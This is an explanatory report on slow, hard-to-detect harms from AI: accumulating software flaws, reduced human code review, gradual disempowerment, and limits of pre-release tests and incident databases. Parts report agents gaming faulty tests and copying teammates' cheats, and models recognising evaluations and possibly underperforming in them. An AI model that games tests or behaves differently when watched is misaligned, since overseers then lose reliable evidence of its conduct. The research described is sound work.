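No comparable record exists for the faults in the world's software, because nobody can list a fault before finding it. A program with a security flaw may work normally for years, because the flaw does harm only when something triggers it, such as an unusual input or an attacker who has discovered it.

The number of hidden faults depends on two flows. Faults enter when people or AI systems write code, and leave when somebody finds and fixes them. If a company adds *a* faults a year and removes a fraction *r* of those present, the total *S* settles where the flows are equal:

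*S* = *a*/*r*

Suppose that each year the company adds 100 faults and removes 20% of the total, so the total stays at 500. AI might double the number of new faults by producing twice as much code of the same quality, or it might double the share of faults that the company finds and fixes.

| Years elapsed | Total if new faults double | Fixed in the coming year | Total if the share fixed doubles | Fixed in the coming year |
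|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100 | 500 | 200 |
| 1 | 600 | 120 | 400 | 160 |
| 5 | 836 | 167 | 269 | 108 |
| 10 | 946 | 189 | 252 | 101 |

In both cases the company soon fixes more than its usual 100 faults a year, but the total nearly doubles in one and halves in the other. If AI has both effects, the company fixes 200 faults a year and the total stays at 500. A rise in the number of faults found therefore doesn't show whether software is becoming safer.

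Counting accidents would reveal the change only slowly, just as it would a shrinking safety margin. If each fault has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, a company that doubles its number of new faults would go over a decade from one serious incident every two years to about one a year.

### More code and less review

AI systems often write insecure code. An early study by Pearce and colleagues, cited in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), found that about 40% of the code GitHub's Copilot wrote in security-sensitive situations was vulnerable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a later test in which 45% of code samples from AI models failed, and newer and larger models did no better. It also describes a study of 7,703 files in public repositories that their authors had attributed to AI. Of these files, 12.1% contained at least one detectable weakness,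 and the rate was highest among files written in Python.

None of these figures shows how many flaws people would have left in the same code. Experiments comparing programmers with and without AI help had partly conflicting results.

There is better evidence that agents copy flaws already present in a program. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in two versions of real software projects, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when that code was insecure. In a separate test, agents wrote new web applications, and the share of results that were both correct and secure was only 3.4 points lower with insecure applications alongside than with none. The larger figure comes from just 20 pairs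 of tasks, all in places where flaws were already known, so the effect on ordinary programming is probably smaller.

Copying changes the arithmetic of hidden faults, because the number of new faults then depends on how many there are already. If agents copy a fraction *c* of the existing faults into new code each year, the total settles at

*S* = *a*/(*r* − *c*)

Suppose 100 faults a year arise by means other than copying, and 20% of existing faults are removed each year. If agents also copied 10% of existing faults each year, the total would eventually settle at 1,000 instead of 500. If they copied 20%, it would grow without limit. Secure neighbouring code, however, made the agents' own code more secure. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their flawed code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, so a second look could remove many faults with little extra work.

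People used to provide that second look. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. But the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

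The share of changes that developers revert has stayed steady, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers revert a change only after noticing a problem, and nobody notices a hidden security flaw until it causes trouble or someone looks for it. Even if the proportion of faulty changes stayed the same, doubling output would double the number of new faults. He et al. note that their data also don't cover defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain.

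Human review of code has also declined at companies that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Compared with the rate for all changes in early 2024, by June 2026 human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes and 46% as many on changes without detectable AI use. Some of this decline may be harmless, if automated reviewers now catch the simple mistakes that people used to point out.

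### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI has also become very good at finding software flaws. Security organisations give each publicly recorded flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. In June 2026 FIRST, an association of security teams, expected about 66,000 CVEs for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 97,664, about twice its total of 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

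VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Part of the increase comes from cataloguers adding old records. The counts also omit many flaws, including those in the small throwaway applications that people now generate with AI and never register anywhere.

Much of the search for software flaws is defensive. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and had found 401 of the 433 itself. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies and other organisations access to its strongest models to search important software. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. This figure can exceed the public total for the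 year because companies may fix flaws in their own products without recording them.

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed steady, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). A steady share still means more exploited flaws as the total grows, since 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400, while 1.4% of the 2025 total would be about 670. However, the US government's list of exploited flaws had shown no increase by July. Flaws found with AI don't seem especially useful to attackers either, who had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. But exploitation has become faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days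 in 2025 to 80.

Fixing flaws still takes human work, and much of the world's software depends on open-source projects that often have only a few volunteer maintainers. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 such projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the numbers differ because VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic also counted those it knew maintainers had patched. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 4,866 flaws were still unfixed on the stricter count.

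The queue looks worse than it is, because Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger after early September and maintainers have probably had little time to address many of them. Some reports are also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, examined 34 from Anthropic and judged that 19 described no vulnerability. Rejecting such reports takes time that maintainers could spend on real flaws.

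A reported flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it goes unfixed, because somebody else may find it. Anthropic says such repeat discoveries are becoming more common as models improve. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Users will learn about these flaws sooner, but maintainers will have less time to fix them before they are made public.

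Some software flaws will never be fixed. VulnCheck published several in a refrigeration controller that supermarkets use, and the manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for the device in March. VulnCheck recorded the first attempt to exploit one of the flaws an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the American vulnerability database.

Counting the flaws that two teams both find makes it possible to estimate how many remain hidden. If one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 20 are the same, the total is probably about 100 × 80 / 20 = 400. The teams have found 160 of them, which leaves 240. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

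The method fails if both teams search in the same way. Suppose they use the same AI model and 60 of the flaws they find are the same. The estimate falls to 133 flaws, of which the teams have found 120 between them, so only 13 seem to remain. If the code really has 400 flaws, 280 remain. A project that wants a realistic estimate should have different models and people search its code independently.

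### Encrypted data that outlives its encryption

Broken encryption is the clearest case of a harm that people may recognise only afterwards. Anyone who can copy encrypted traffic can store it and read it years later if the encryption fails, and the people who sent the messages may never find out.

Encrypted messages have been decoded years after they were sent. American codebreakers worked for years on Soviet telegrams copied during the Second World War. In 1949, a message from 1944 helped them identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviet Union atomic bomb secrets. The US government did not reveal the programme to the public until 1995.

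Better encryption protects only what people send after they adopt it. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years, it switches to safe encryption in 2030, and someone breaks the old kind in 2035. Anyone who kept copies of the records it sent between 2010 and 2030 can then read them while they are still sensitive. Switching in 2027 would protect the last three of those 20 years, but by 2035 the hospital can do nothing to protect the rest.

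Until recently, experts' main worry about encryption was quantum computers, experimental machines that could one day solve the mathematical problems on which much of it relies. The US standards agency NIST published replacement encryption methods, known as post-quantum standards, in 2024. Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* reports that these already protect 73% of the traffic from human users passing through the network company Cloudflare, but that NIST thinks replacing the old methods everywhere could take 10 to 20 years. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government systems to switch faster. It said adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

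Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that AI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company had separately discovered such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. Three US agencies had already said that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Even so, both companies brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

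The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two findings in detail, neither of which affected systems in use. Secrecy is sensible when publication would help anyone holding stolen data, but it leaves organisations unable to tell which of their old traffic is at risk and outside researchers unable to check how serious the weaknesses are. Even without an immediate threat, the weaknesses remain a concern for anyone whose data must stay secret for another 20 years.

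AI did not create these weaknesses, and may have shortened the time they went unrecognised by finding them before an enemy did. But an intelligence agency that had found them first would have had good reason to keep them secret. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, devised the method now called RSA in 1973, four years before academics invented it independently, and the agency kept their work secret until 1997.

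### Faults that appear only between agents

Some faults appear only when programs interact. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to set the price of the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper, and the other at 1.270589 times its rival's. Each round of adjustments raised prices by about 27%, until one copy cost more than $23 million. Either rule was harmless against a competitor with a fixed price, so testing one program alone would not have revealed the fault.

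AI agents can affect one another in complicated ways because they read and build on each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether cheating spreads between agents, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Agents were told not to cheat and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it broke the rules to pass the faulty test.

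In the main experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their members' earlier work. Among agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

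Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest members posted warnings, compared with 30% where they stayed silent. But warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat.

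A fault that is rare in one agent can become likely in a group. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. The others may then copy it. A company that tested its agents only one at a time would find the 7% chance but miss both the higher risk in a group and the copying, even if no agent recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

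Vaid's results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results also varied greatly with the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in the large networks cheated. The experiments do establish that good behaviour by a single agent is weak evidence about how a team of agents will behave.

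### When many organisations rely on one model

Agents don't need to communicate to fail together. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI model that fails on one day in 1,000. If they use different models that fail independently, five or more hospitals will have a failure on the same day about once in 40,000 years. If they all use the same model, all 100 will fail on the same day about once every three years. That is more dangerous because a hospital whose model fails can send patients elsewhere only if other hospitals are still working. Each hospital has the same number of bad days on average in both cases, so no hospital could detect the shared risk from its own records.

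Ordinary software has already caused failures of this kind. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations.

A subtle mistake in a shared model could go unnoticed for much longer than an outage, because people often discover errors by comparing one organisation with another. If a single hospital's software missed a certain kind of tumour, its results would eventually look worse than its neighbours', but that comparison would not reveal the problem if every hospital used the same software.

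Sharing a model also has advantages. A large developer can spend more on testing than 100 small ones, and can correct a mistake for all its customers at once. If the shared model failed only one day in 10,000, the hospitals would have a tenth as many failures in total, but each time the model failed, it would fail at all of them at once. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is for 100 hospitals to fail at once than on 100 separate days.

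Hospitals could keep most of these advantages by having a different model ready as a backup and practising the switch.

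## Weaker human influence over companies, governments and culture

As institutions hand more of their work to AI, they depend less on people and may have less reason to serve them. The resulting slow loss of human influence over institutions is called gradual disempowerment, a name Jan Kulveit and five co-authors gave it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that the loss could become irreversible, and amount to an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

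People could lose their influence and still be numerous and comfortable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. A country that could still switch off its AI systems and govern itself would not meet that condition.

### How institutions could come to need people less

The argument's premise is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law. Newspapers and film studios need people's talent and attention. People can withhold all of these, which gives them bargaining power. Laws and elections also protect people, but some of these protections date from times when rulers needed mass cooperation. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women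 in 1918, after more than three years of war that had depended on their work and military service.

AI could replace much of what people supply to companies and governments. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* imagines a hammer manufacturer whose robots work faster than its factory workers and whose AI agents can run the business side. A government could tax AI companies instead of wages and use machines for much of its policing. A strike loses its force once the company can manage without the strikers, even if AI isn't better than people at everything.

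Competition favours institutions that hand decisions to AI. Suppose companies run by AI produce 10% of a country's output and grow by 20% a year, while companies in which people approve every important decision produce the rest and grow by 5%. After 17 years the AI-run companies would produce more than half of the output, and after 30 years 86%. By year 17 the human-run companies would also have more than doubled their output, so their managers may not feel that they are losing anything.

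Losses of human influence over the economy, the state and culture can reinforce one another. If fewer people earn wages, the government depends more on taxes from AI companies and has more reason to listen to them. The companies can also pay for lobbying and for media that make AI's growing role seem natural. Voters who accept that role are less likely to elect politicians who would limit it, so companies can replace more workers. This is a prediction, and the long fall in workers' share of income does not show that the process has begun.

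Human influence can weaken through steps that each look like an improvement. Suppose a government lets an AI that always follows its instructions decide claims for disability benefit, because it decides them in a day instead of six weeks and makes fewer mistakes. Officials check every decision at first, then only the appeals, and eventually the AI handles the appeals too. Claimants benefit from each change. But if ministers later make the rules harsher, no official will meet the claimants, protest to a superior or refuse to carry out the rules, and few people will know how to run the office without AI.

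*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which officials who delegate more to AI get worse at making decisions. Their involvement then looks even less efficient, so delegating more seems reasonable. People keep their votes and formal authority but lose the ability to challenge what the system does.

### When the measurements look good

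Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described a similar decline in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. A campaign can use trial and error to find a message that persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not to discover whether electing her would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to help most with goals that people can measure easily and soon.

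For example, an AI system searching for policies that reduce recorded crime could recommend making crimes more tedious to report, without anyone intending to deceive the public. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them, so the police record 500. If crime rises to 1,200 but the tedious procedure means that victims report only 30% of crimes, the police will record 360. Police records have misled people without AI too. In 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its official quality mark from police-recorded crime in England and Wales, after evidence that forces had failed to record many offences.

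Statisticians could compare those records with a survey that asked people what crimes they had suffered. Christiano expects people to keep correcting bad measures like this for a while. But as the systems grow more complex, people may need AI to design the corrections, and that AI will also pursue something easy to measure. Investors might own shares in very profitable companies but hear only from advisers who mislead them about what their money achieves.

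Many people would be getting richer, so well-informed observers could disagree about whether things were going well. Most people might never agree that something had gone wrong, in which case the recognition lag would never end.

The essay describes a mechanism but gives no data. AI could make independent checks, such as surveys, much cheaper. The essay also assumes that developers have failed to make AI do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if developers made each individual system do what its users intend.

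### Votes and property

Institutions often serve people whose work they do not need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, partly because pensioners vote. Oil-rich states are a better test, because they can fund themselves without taxing most citizens much. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that these states tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that rising oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian.

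Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' money. But Norway still needs citizens to serve as soldiers, police officers and officials, as every country has so far.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people will still own companies and computers even if AI does all the work, so the income will go to them. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

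David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, drew a historical parallel in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly did not share in the wealth it created. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads.

The parallel is imperfect, because people can buy shares in AI companies and many landed families stayed very rich for another century. But it shows that people can lose influence without anyone confiscating what they own. Property would also protect people very unequally, because the richest tenth of American households hold nearly 90% of the shares that households own. Most people would have little bargaining power beyond their votes. Davidson accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated, but sees no reason why the owners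 would lose it too.

### Assistants that warn their users

Davidson also argues that well-aligned assistants would warn the leaders of governments and AI companies if their decisions were leading to disaster. Only a few countries and companies would have to agree to stop, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

Cooperation also depends on how quickly each side can detect cheating. Suppose two rival countries each gain 3 a year if both limit how much they hand over to AI, and 1 if neither does. A country that breaks the limits alone gains 5 a year until its rival finds out and breaks them too. If that takes one year, any country that values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's does better by keeping the limits. If it takes three years, the threshold rises to about 80%. If a temporary lead would become permanent, the threat of later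 retaliation cannot deter cheating.

Ordinary users might not choose an assistant that gives unwelcome warnings. Davidson imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms that adapt their models. In this world, people buy assistants that play down the risks. People also treat warnings as attacks on their status and adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. This scenario is consistent with the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots. Davidson found it more convincing than expected, but still guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite properly aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

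An assistant can gain influence even if it only gives advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this happening as users stop checking its answers. Suppose a user checks 90% of answers at first and catches every mistake in those, but checks a tenth less often each month. After a year, the user will accept about 75% of mistakes instead of 10%, even though the assistant is no less accurate. A test before release would miss this change because it happens in the user.

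*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, more often when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. The study could not track what people did afterwards, and harm to individual users is different from a loss of influence over institutions. But it suggests the two could be linked if people working with AI outcompeted people working alone, while producing work that reflected human values poorly.

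### Competition that serves people

Competition usually forces companies to give customers more of what they want, and Davidson applies this to culture. AI may produce most films and books, but if people have the money, their choices will still determine which ones succeed. People who choose things that help them flourish will visibly do better than those who choose addictive ones, so others will copy them.

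Competition works best when customers can quickly see a benefit or harm and connect it with the product. A company may lose customers within days if its assistant gives absurd advice, as OpenAI might have if it had not withdrawn the update that made its assistant flatter users. It is much less likely to lose them over a harm that takes ten years to appear or falls on somebody else. Companies also compete for customers who have money to spend, so if a few owners or AI-run companies do most of the buying, serving everyone else becomes less profitable.

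### When a few people no longer need the rest

Replacing people with machines could also leave a small group with extraordinary power. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people: soldiers and police to enforce their orders, officials to run the government and workers to pay for it all. If machines did this work, Ball writes, ordinary people might have little or no say in how their country was governed.

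People have stopped attempts to seize power by refusing orders. In August 1991 Communist hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. If a coup needs 100 commanders and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI cuts the number of commanders needed to ten, that chance rises to about 60%. Real refusals are not independent, and one may not be enough to stop a coup, but the example shows how much harder a coup can be when it needs many people to cooperate.

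Jedlička expects people whose living depends on AI to form a political bloc to defend it, and people who have lost jobs or autonomy to form another against it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, however, argues that security forces strengthened by AI would probably contain any revolt. Unlike soldiers, who have sometimes joined revolutions, machines under the government's control would not join a revolt.

The two hazards differ most clearly in who has power at the end. When power becomes concentrated, a few people direct the institutions and benefit from them. In full gradual disempowerment nobody does, and even presidents and chief executives only approve decisions they can no longer change. Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment can also happen without anyone seeking power. The two hazards can overlap. Davidson thinks market competition could leave a small elite in charge and most people powerless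 without any plot.

The remedies also differ. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, check it for secret loyalties, and require several people to authorise its use by the police or the army. These measures would do little against gradual disempowerment, in which every order may be legal. Spreading advanced AI among many companies and countries makes it harder for one group to dominate, but can also increase the competitive pressure to remove people from decisions.

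### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about how much people should deliberately hand over to AI. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions at the company.

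Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. This argument illustrates how competition could lead people to give up control they would rather keep.

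Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post, in which he calls handing government to AI "a terrible idea" and compares it to autocracy. He argues that even if autocrats made better decisions, which he doubts, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

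Those remarks do not show that Amodei wants AI to govern. He predicted that AI systems would lead research and order people around. In an essay, he raised an economy in which AI distributes resources as one possibility, and the February remark was about particular kinds of decision. His denial does not settle what some of his employees believe.

Rival executives also supported human control in public statements. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected such a handover too. Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

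Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction is harder to apply inside a government, where drafting a bill, estimating its cost and answering citizens' letters are all tasks. A state could automate them one by one without deciding to hand over power. Anthropic has a similar problem with its own research. Amodei said he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own, but he did not say where the limit should be. In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code.

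Although none of these executives defended handing over society as a whole, Ball thinks much of the industry quietly expects it to happen. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that people expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the same lecture, Ball argues that owners will have a powerful incentive to stop directing a company once human involvement only slows it down. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz doubts that AI companies have a workable plan for avoiding a handover if they build superintelligence.

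Davidson thinks that not handing control to reliably aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. The AI's better decisions might even give people more of what they want. But people would need to be able to tell whether the AI was still serving them, and to take back control if it was not.

### Measuring human influence

Researchers have few ways to tell whether people are losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents effective human agency by a number from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, because one number cannot show whose influence counts or over which decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more concrete indicators, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human influence in armed forces may decline too subtly to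 detect before people have given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and for studies that follow the same systems over time.

The amount of work that AI does is by itself a poor measure of human influence, because a minister who delegates to a good adviser may achieve more of what she wants. A better measure would show whether decisions change when people want something different. In a 2014 study that did not consider AI, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American public opinion on 1,779 policy questions with what the government later did. Once they accounted for the preferences of rich people and interest groups, those of average citizens seemed to have almost no effect. Other researchers objected that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these questions, which left few cases that could show whose preferences mattered.

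Governments could support similar studies now to provide a baseline for measuring changes as they adopt AI. Without one, a later finding that the public had little influence would not show that AI was the cause.

Institutions could also test their control. Each month a ministry could choose a few decisions at random, have officials make them without AI, and record how long each decision took and whether other departments carried it out. If officials needed more time every year, or automated systems elsewhere overrode their decisions, the ministry would know, while it still had people who could do the work, that it was losing control.

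## Why slow harms are hard to measure and trace to a cause

Researchers who want to know whether AI is slowly harming a whole society rarely know what to examine, and rarely have a case without AI for comparison. A ministry testing its own control has both, because it knows which decisions to examine and can still make some of them without AI. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, the computer scientists Dawei Li, Bohan Jiang and Huan Liu name observability, attribution and measurement as obstacles to studying such harms.

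A harm is observable if it leaves something that other people can inspect. Anyone can copy a chatbot's dangerous answer and send it to the developer, but a user who gradually stops considering other people's views leaves no such record. Attributing a harm to AI means showing that AI caused it, which the surveys linking AI companions to loneliness could not do. Delay makes attribution harder because other possible causes accumulate. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes earlier work that contrasts such harms with an oil leak, which people can see at once and trace to a ship or a pipe. Measurement is difficult because researchers must choose what to count, for how long, and how large a change would matter.

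Li, Jiang and Liu use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that develop through repeated use, because safety assessments focus on vivid catastrophes, single answers and identifiable incidents. Their example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and keep offering them, until the user finds it hard to consider others.

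The paper presents this as a possibility to investigate and has no data on how often it happens. It also accepts that many changes in users are improvements. The word "neglect" implies that people underestimate these harms, which nobody can show without measuring them. The paper has a much stronger case for its narrower claim that good single answers do not establish that months of use are safe.

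### Tests before release

Developers usually test a model before release by giving it many prompts and scoring the answers. Suppose each day's chat made a user 0.5% less likely to ask a friend for advice. A test of one conversation would not detect such a small change, but if the effect compounded daily, the user would be 84% less likely to ask a friend after a year. Real effects may fade or reverse instead, so nobody can calculate the effect of a year's use from one day's. Developers can run long conversations with simulated users, but these cannot show whether real people become dependent.

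Tests on people can last somewhat longer. Li, Jiang and Liu cite a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-life social contacts. Three weeks is still short compared with the years people may spend using an assistant.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. In 96% of cases, a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Bengio and colleagues warn that, for this reason, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and might deliberately underperform in them, according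 to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2% of real tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of only 0.2%. However, a model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, and one that is equally suspicious in real use may behave equally well there.

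A model's ability to recognise when it is being tested matters most for misbehaviour it could hide. It matters little for deskilling, because people can lose skills by relying on good answers. A model that causes harm this way would pass its tests even if it never recognised them.

### What incident databases can count

The main public records of harm from released AI systems are incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collect mostly news reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. Developers can keep much fuller records of their own systems without sharing them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that relying on the media over-represents large companies in English-speaking countries.

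A rising count does not necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that it mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

If AI use triples while harm per use halves and the share of harms reported doubles, the number of reported harms will triple, but actual harm will rise by only 50%.

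Mengesha and colleagues compared reported and estimated numbers of American conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, of which only six described individual people. The researchers used OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use to estimate that there were actually about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations in which users sought this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. This suggests that chatbots became safer per conversation even though the number of bad conversations grew.

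These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. The researchers calculate only a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. A bad reply also does not necessarily injure anyone. But even if the estimate for 2025 were a hundred times too high, there would have been 40,000 such conversations, compared with 12 entries.

Gradual harm often produces no event for a database to record. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, counting only events or episodes that had become public. One is the death of Sewell Setzer III after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Jiao and colleagues classify it by its outcome, loss of life, and note that it could have happened without any single message crossing a safety threshold. A teenager who only became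 withdrawn over months of similar conversations would probably never appear in a database.

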